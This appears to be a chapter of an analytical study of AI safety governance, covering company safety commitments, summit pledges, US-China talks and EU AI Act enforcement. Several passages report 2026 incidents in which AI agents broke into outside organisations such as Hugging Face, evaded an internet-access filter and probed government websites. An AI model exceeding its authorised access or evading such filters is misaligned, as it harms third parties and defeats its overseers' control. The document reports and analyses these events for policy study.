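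## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

The firms whose heads signed the May 2023 statement have since made several sets of public promises about safety, usually at a government's invitation. One promise, not to build a model whose risks the company could not contain, would be a drastic step if a company carried it out in full. Much of the rest was closer to ordinary good practice.

### The White House commitments of 2023

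In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, which the Biden White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have staff and outsiders red-team new models for dangers including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal employees, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on harms such as bias, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

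Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than every model already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that always trailed the leaders might never have had a model that qualified. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which eight more companies signed in September, closed this gap for them by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple joined in July 2024.

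The text set no penalty for a breach and assigned nobody to check compliance. The companies intended to keep their promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Many AI companies already practised red-teaming, one of the promised measures, according to *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a note by the law firm WilmerHale. The administration did not cite the framing of the 2023 warnings. It spoke of risks to American society, the economy and national security, and self-replication was the only item on the list that came close to loss of control.

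### The Seoul promise not to build

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included xAI, Samsung, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, and the number later rose to 20. The commitments, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one.

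In the strictest clause, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they have no safeguards that would "keep risks below the thresholds". This is the closest a large group of developers has come to the restraint the March 2023 letter demanded. On paper it goes further than a six-month pause, because it has no end date.

The companies kept most of the control. Each one set its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. It could also change its approach if it publicly explained why. As in 2023, there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when the magazine asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, the department replied that the agreements "speak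 for themselves".

### Did the companies keep their promises?

The most thorough check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

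The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, but half of them passed at least partly because they made no models of that kind. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, both through their testing agreements with the American safety institute.

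These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Apart from the public reports, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, and a firm may have good reasons not to reveal how it protects its model weights. Some low scores could therefore reflect a lack of disclosure. High scores don't show that the commitments changed anything, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories report after six months on what they have changed, which would help with both problems.

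Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because the companies had promised a document by a certain date. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories had not published a safety framework by November 2025, including all three Chinese ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 existing frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

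Stelling and colleagues rated only what companies wrote down, not what they did, and they acknowledge that it may be unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. Their findings on wording are directly relevant to the Seoul clause. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause in development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Several measured their own risk against that of competitors, so if one company became less careful, the others could follow without breaking their frameworks. Safeguards against loss of control were among the weakest parts of the frameworks and consisted mostly of open research questions.

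*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compared several kinds of AI governance and rated the voluntary commitments "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. It points out that companies can revise the commitments on their own and don't have to justify their safety decisions to anyone.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, four months after its chief executive signed the statement on extinction. The policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. If the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This promise was stricter than most rivals', and Anthropic kept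 it in the policy through several revisions.

Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. It explained in its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if one stopped while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive had told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

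Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay, both for models that could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It will hold such a model back if it clearly leads the field and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only as long as it believes its lead is significant. It will also hold the model back if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Otherwise, the company relies on openness. It promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, outside reviewers in some cases, and a list of safety aims that it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

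In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic could answer that the policy had always allowed for revision, and that it announced the change before any model had forced a decision. Its argument about competitors also has some merit. But the problem was well known in 2023, when the March letter asked all the key developers to stop together, so a company that promised to stop alone presumably knew that others might not.

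The 2026 policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul clause, which Anthropic signed and which makes no exception for what competitors do. The policy lets Anthropic go ahead even when it considers the industry's overall risk high, if its own contribution is small enough and both its board and the trust that helps govern the company approve. Anthropic might reply that the Seoul text lets each company define its thresholds broadly, but on that reading the clause never restrained anyone very much.

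*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes companies as moving from voluntary commitments towards specific requirements. That may be true of testing and paperwork, but the company with the highest-scoring framework moved away from specific requirements on when to stop.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Within six months of that change, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their own work because of a series of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) did things that nobody had authorised. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls these incidents the first real cases of "bounded" loss of control, which is serious but can be contained, and says that they involved all the leading companies.

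The best known incident happened in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

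OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in training evaded a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within the limits of its task in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

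The companies gave up more by pausing than they had visibly given up under any of the written promises. The pauses also weaken Anthropic's case against pausing alone, at least for short, partial pauses, since it paused in August and seems to have remained among the leading companies. But the companies mostly acted after something had gone wrong, whereas the Seoul clause was meant to prevent harm. In a partial exception on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It began releasing the model less than a month later.

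Outsiders have little means of judging how complete any of this was, and largely have to rely on each company's own account of what it paused and when it resumed. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the companies disclose what their agents are doing voluntarily and irregularly, and that each uses its own measures. Supervision inside the companies is also limited. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

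### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had accepted the commitments of July 2023.

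The one-page text sets out four layers of control. A company monitors the abilities and behaviour of its models, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems, which plainly reflects the summer's events. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives the results and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

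Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It has no legal force, although the text leaves open that its terms might later become law. It improves on the earlier promises by adding an outside evaluator and a board committee, which could supply some of the independent oversight that Stelling and colleagues had found largely missing from the companies' frameworks. But unlike the Seoul commitments, its four layers include no threshold at which a company would have to stop. On this point the promises of 2026 are weaker than those of 2024, even though the incidents had made the danger easier to see.

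### Codes in other industries

Other industries have also tried to regulate themselves after a scare. American chemical manufacturers adopted a code called Responsible Care after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. For years the code had no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical firms. This is a discouraging precedent for the AI commitments, which resemble the early version of the code.

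The American nuclear industry did better after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers to inspect and grade plants. The grades affect the utilities' insurance premiums, and a federal regulator that can close plants backs the arrangement. The utilities also believed that one more bad accident anywhere could put them all out of business. AI companies may come to feel the same way about each other's agents, but the accord does not provide for common inspectors or grades.

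The nearest parallel to the pauses comes from biology. In 1974 a group of leading scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and the federal government issued guidelines in 1976. Most of those researchers worked at universities and relied on public grants, so they had much less to lose from waiting than an AI company does.

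### Can an unenforceable promise be extraordinary?

None of these voluntary commitments seems to be an extraordinary measure. A sceptic might argue that this is because an extraordinary measure is a serious use of power and nobody can enforce these promises, but that reasoning is doubtful.

The promises have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* argues that it could treat a broken public commitment as deception. The agency has brought hundreds of similar cases over privacy policies, though most ended in settlements. California can now also fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

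Whether a measure can be enforced has little to do with whether it breaks rules. If the leading companies had jointly agreed to stop training models, no court would have enforced the agreement, yet it might have violated competition law, which restricts deals between rivals to limit output. If they had gone ahead anyway and cited the risk of human extinction, the agreement would have been a fair candidate for an extraordinary measure by private actors. The actual commitments avoided this legal risk because each company promised only to restrain itself.

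The better reason for not calling the commitments extraordinary is that the companies set aside no rules and overrode nobody's rights. A firm is free to test its products, publish reports and switch off its own computers. The commitments are not extraordinary by Floyd's test either, which is whether most reasonable people would find a measure unacceptable, because few people object to a company being careful.

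It is easier to argue that some companies securitized AI under Floyd's revised theory, which does not require anything extraordinary. Anthropic is the strongest example. Its chief executive signed the statement on extinction, the company then bound itself to new procedures, and Anthropic gives "existential threats" as an example of the catastrophic risks that the policy exists to manage. It is harder to say whether the company thinks of this as security or simply as responsible engineering. If it did securitize AI in 2023, it gave up the most demanding part of its response in 2026 without saying that the threat had receded.

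### Informal pressure and normal procedure

The other argument is that a president who calls executives to the White House and obtains promises from them has changed how an industry behaves without legislation, public comment or court review. That looks like a departure from normal procedure, and Roe's "silence and speed" describes parts of it well. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met Vice President Kamala Harris in May 2023, and the commitments were ready by July. Congress was still gathering information and was not close to passing a law, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*. Companies that sell to the government or fear its regulators may also find such an invitation hard to decline.

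American presidents, however, have long put pressure on companies in this way, sometimes much more forcefully. In 1962 John F. Kennedy made the steel companies withdraw a price rise by denouncing them on television and starting antitrust investigations, and he did so to control inflation rather than to address a threat to survival. The pressure over AI looks mild by comparison. Apple stayed out for a year, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign in 2026, all without any obvious penalty. The administration also published the text of the commitments in 2023 and said it wanted legislation to follow.

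The White House also lacked the power to impose stronger measures on its own. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), regretted that the administration's work on AI had produced mostly nonbinding statements, and thought that going further would take an act of Congress. The companies' promises were what a president could get without one, which suggests that the government had too little power, not that it had seized more. The case for calling the commitments an extraordinary measure would be much stronger if officials had threatened to use emergency powers against any company that refused to sign.

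## Pledges at international summits

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four summits on AI, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. No state gave anything up at any of the four, such as its freedom to build whatever models it liked or its right to keep foreign inspectors out. One might expect at least one state to have done so if states had come to see AI as a danger to all of humanity. The summits did produce a lasting scientific report, and the United Nations, and later the United States and China, started talks of their own.

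### Bletchley and Seoul

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models (UK government, 2023, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*), which is a weaker claim than that AI could cause human extinction. They undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in response, cooperating where appropriate and accepting that policies might differ between countries. The declaration had no legal force, committed no money and did not assign anyone to monitor what the signatories did next.

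The following day a smaller group discussed the testing of new models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of ten countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies. China, which had joined the statement of principle, did not take part in this session, which was the closest to practical work.

The same ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they supported one another's efforts to create safety institutes and said they would "strive to promote cooperation" on research. They also took note of the promises companies made at the summit. The declaration did not require any government to do anything it was not already doing.

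The next day, ministers from a larger group of 27 countries and the EU went further, agreeing to work out shared thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. China did not sign this time. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) gave examples of models that might cross these thresholds, including one that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself.

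This was probably the most specific pledge in the series. Common thresholds would have given governments an agreed definition of a dangerous model, though each would still have had to decide what to do when a company built one. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France, but no shared thresholds appeared there, and companies kept setting their own.

### Paris and New Delhi

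The French government's AI Action Summit had a much broader agenda and drew participants from more than 100 countries. In its official statement (AI Action Summit, 2025), they aimed to serve the public interest and narrow the gap between countries in access to digital technology. They also endorsed the principle that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies". The phrase comes from debates about development finance and suggests national control rather than outside limits on what a state may do.

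Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that India, China, the European Commission and more than 50 other countries signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused. It also reported that organisers had sidelined discussion of AI's risks. The two governments had different complaints. Officials from Britain, which had started the series of summits fifteen months earlier, said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

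The EU's records show how little the statement required of its signatories. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records the approval of a non-binding instrument. Every delegation voted in favour between 5 February and the following evening, which is faster than governments usually agree to demanding commitments.

Unlike the Bletchley summit, the Paris summit attracted money. France and other backers launched a foundation for public-interest AI with an initial $400 million, and French president Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. Nearly all of the money was for building and using AI, which is presumably not how a government would spend it if it were trying to contain a threat to human survival.

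The New Delhi summit of February 2026 continued in this direction. Its main subject was how developing countries could share in the benefits of AI, and the declaration offered voluntary arrangements for sharing computing resources, tools and good practice. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. The United States still opposed international rules, and Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

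States have negotiated one binding treaty on AI, but they did so outside the summits. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened it for signature in September 2024. The treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and states do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Most military programmes and secret government work on frontier models would therefore be exempt.

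### The scientific report and the UN bodies

The most durable product of the Bletchley summit is the International AI Safety Report. Sunak's government asked Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both 2023 letters, to lead it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate an advisory panel. Staff from the British institute organise the work.

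Sunak took his inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. That process is slow, but it makes it awkward for governments to dispute the findings afterwards. Bengio and his co-authors decide what goes into their report, so they can publish faster and write more freely, but governments can ignore the result more easily. The report also makes no policy recommendations. The United States reportedly declined to back the second edition after supporting the first. The report is useful to governments that want to act, and Corry would recognise it as a typical tool of risk management, but funding it did not restrict what any state could do.

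The UN has since set up a similar body. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is to publish an annual assessment without telling governments what to do, and the Dialogue is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Guterres's advisory board had recommended both in the report where it declined to back an agency with inspectors. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

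The Assembly also confined both bodies to non-military uses of AI. This made agreement easier, but it excluded the programmes that states guard most closely. The UN process has the widest membership of any of these efforts and may be the fairest to smaller countries. However, the United States, home to the leading AI companies, opposes the panel, and neither body can require a government or a company to give it access.

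### Washington and Beijing

If humanity has to rely on the great powers for protection, as Buzan and Wæver thought, an agreement between the United States and China would matter more than a declaration with 90 signatories. The two countries had held one round of official talks on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold new talks, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The former American officials he interviewed thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities, and a shared danger was not their main argument.

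The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), which carried the White House version, agree on the substance and describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

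The incident channel could be valuable, especially after the summer in which agents built on OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems. But before it can work, each government would need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the focus to be on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI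 Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Officials set the next round of the US-China dialogue on AI for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site United Daily News. Neither side seems to have published an account by early December, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the closest either country has come to accepting a limit on its own AI programme. If both governments meant it, each would be giving up a possible military advantage, because a machine can choose and attack targets faster than a person.

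There are several reasons to be cautious about the agreement. The leaders did not mention it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, notes that China's account of the meeting said the two countries would keep AI under human control but mentioned no restriction on military systems. Nobody has explained which operations count as major, how closely a person has to be involved, or how either side would verify the other's compliance. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the idea is only partly new. And a rule about how armies use AI would not slow the development of more powerful models, which is what most of the 2023 signatories were worried about.

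Trump was much clearer about what he would not accept. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him telling Asian and Pacific leaders at Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that each country should regulate itself. In the same week, his administration tightened its limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips, including chips they rented in other countries. Beijing called this "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The United States was restraining a rival's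 AI development while accepting no restraints on its own.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. He thinks China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. He may well be right, and his account matches the pattern Sears described, in which great powers fear each other more than the technology.

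### The Baruch Plan

Governments have discussed far larger sacrifices. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with uranium mining, and license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face punishment, which permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

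The plan failed. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and discuss inspection later, and it would not give up its veto. It abstained when the commission approved the plan in December 1946, and the proposal went no further in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Some historians doubt that the American government ever expected the Soviet Union to agree, since the plan let the United States keep its weapons until all other countries had submitted to control.

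Even so, Baruch's proposal is a useful benchmark for a state offering to give up some sovereignty for the sake of humanity. The United States, which was ahead, offered on certain conditions to hand its most powerful technology to an international body. No government with a leading AI industry has proposed anything similar. The closest proposals in 2023 came from company executives and campaigners.

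Falling short of the Baruch Plan is not a fair criticism of the AI summits, because that plan never took effect. Its failure suggests that states may refuse far-reaching limits even after seeing two cities destroyed, so their refusal over AI is weak evidence that they think the danger is imaginary. But it is good evidence that they did not treat the danger as a reason to suspend the normal rules between states. Nobody at the summits challenged the most basic of those rules, that a government cannot be bound without its consent.

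### Speed and attendance

The Bletchley summit is the best case for calling any of this extraordinary. Sunak announced it in June 2023, about a week after the statement on extinction, and less than five months later he had persuaded the United States and China to endorse the same text. Two weeks before the summit, the United States had tightened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Some British politicians, including the former prime minister Liz Truss, objected to inviting China. In his closing speech, Sunak (2023) answered those who had said that China should not come or would never agree to anything. He had some right to be pleased, because diplomats often spend years on a text of this kind.

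The summit might count as extraordinary under Sarah Léonard's test of whether a policy is unusual, since no government had held one like it on AI before. It would probably also count as securitization under Floyd's revised theory, because Sunak justified it by a danger to people everywhere. The signatures are some of the best evidence that other governments accepted at least part of the claim, which matters on the looser reading of the 1998 book. But the catastrophe they acknowledged was only a potential one, and the text they signed opened with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI.

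Sunak did something new and did it quickly, but he skipped no required step. Governments negotiate declarations under their ordinary powers over foreign policy, and parliaments do not usually vote on non-binding ones. Rivals also meet in a hurry fairly often when they are frightened. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states took five months to adopt a convention that obliges them to warn one another of nuclear accidents whose effects might cross a border. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it, and it was binding, unlike anything from the AI summits. Few people would describe it as a departure from normal politics. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 has a similar purpose, but so far it has no treaty and no agreed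 definition of an incident.

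## The EU AI Act and US state laws

Unlike the summit pledges, the European Union's AI Act and a few American state laws bind AI developers and carry fines. They also have some of the clearest links to the 2023 warnings. Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement while the EU was still negotiating its law, and an arm of the group that organised the statement co-sponsored a bill in California. Even so, the duties legislators enacted look much more like product-safety law than emergency law.

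### What the EU requires of the largest models

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. One chapter covers general-purpose models, and its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to do large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the classification rule, presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities, and can change the threshold as technology develops. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a few companies were building at the time.

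The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. GPT-4 used about twice as much computation as the EU's threshold, by the published estimate, so unlike Biden, the EU was regulating a kind of model that people were already using.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A developer must tell the Commission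 when a model crosses the threshold but doesn't need a licence.

### How the rules entered the Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, and its proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. Member states added some in 2022. After the release of ChatGPT that November, the European Parliament wanted stricter rules.

The March 2023 letter had some influence at this stage. In April, twelve members of the Parliament who were working on the bill replied publicly that some of the letter's statements were unnecessarily alarmist, but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. In June the Parliament adopted a position that required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce risks. The Parliament and the member states added a compute threshold in negotiations that autumn, after von der Leyen's speech.

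In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly because they feared for European companies such as Mistral. The threshold also made the rules easier to accept, since it reserved the strictest duties for the very largest models, and probably no European model was above it at the time. Negotiators reached a deal that December after three days of talks.

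The 2023 framing therefore probably helped put loss of control on the agenda, but its effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which would have made a law without rules for such models look out of date anyway. The Act's final text is much less dramatic than the extinction statement. Its preamble mentions models that copy themselves and problems of human control, but the largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that affects an entire city, field of activity or community.

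The Act's legal basis was also ordinary. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely. A secondary basis covers data protection. The EU's *Safer and more transparent AI* describes the Act as creating a single market with common rules while protecting health, safety and rights. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

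Laws based on Article 114 go through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Parliament and the member states' governments can both amend a proposal and must both approve it. The Parliament passed the Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and it entered into force that August, more than three years after the proposal. The EU has a faster route for severe economic difficulties under Article 122, which lets governments act without the Parliament's consent. Governments used it in 2022 to cap electricity producers' revenues during the energy crisis, but they did not use it for AI.

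Roe might still object to how negotiators settled the rules on systemic risk. They worked in private, and the Commission's original impact assessment could not have examined a threshold that nobody had yet proposed. But EU institutions negotiate most of their laws this way, and the Parliament had three months to consider the result before it voted.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties on providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

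The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, although Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other set, mainly about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

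After the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies on 11 September to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls a recall the harshest remedy in the Act and says the Commission had not previously raised it publicly in connection with actual incidents.

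In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing the same report, says both companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient. On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted that officials had learned of some incidents from the press.

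It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the agents' escapes. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

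By early December the Commission had apparently not imposed a fine or ordered a recall. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, campaigners urged EU leaders to use every available power, including fines and removal from the market, and pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the research group Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

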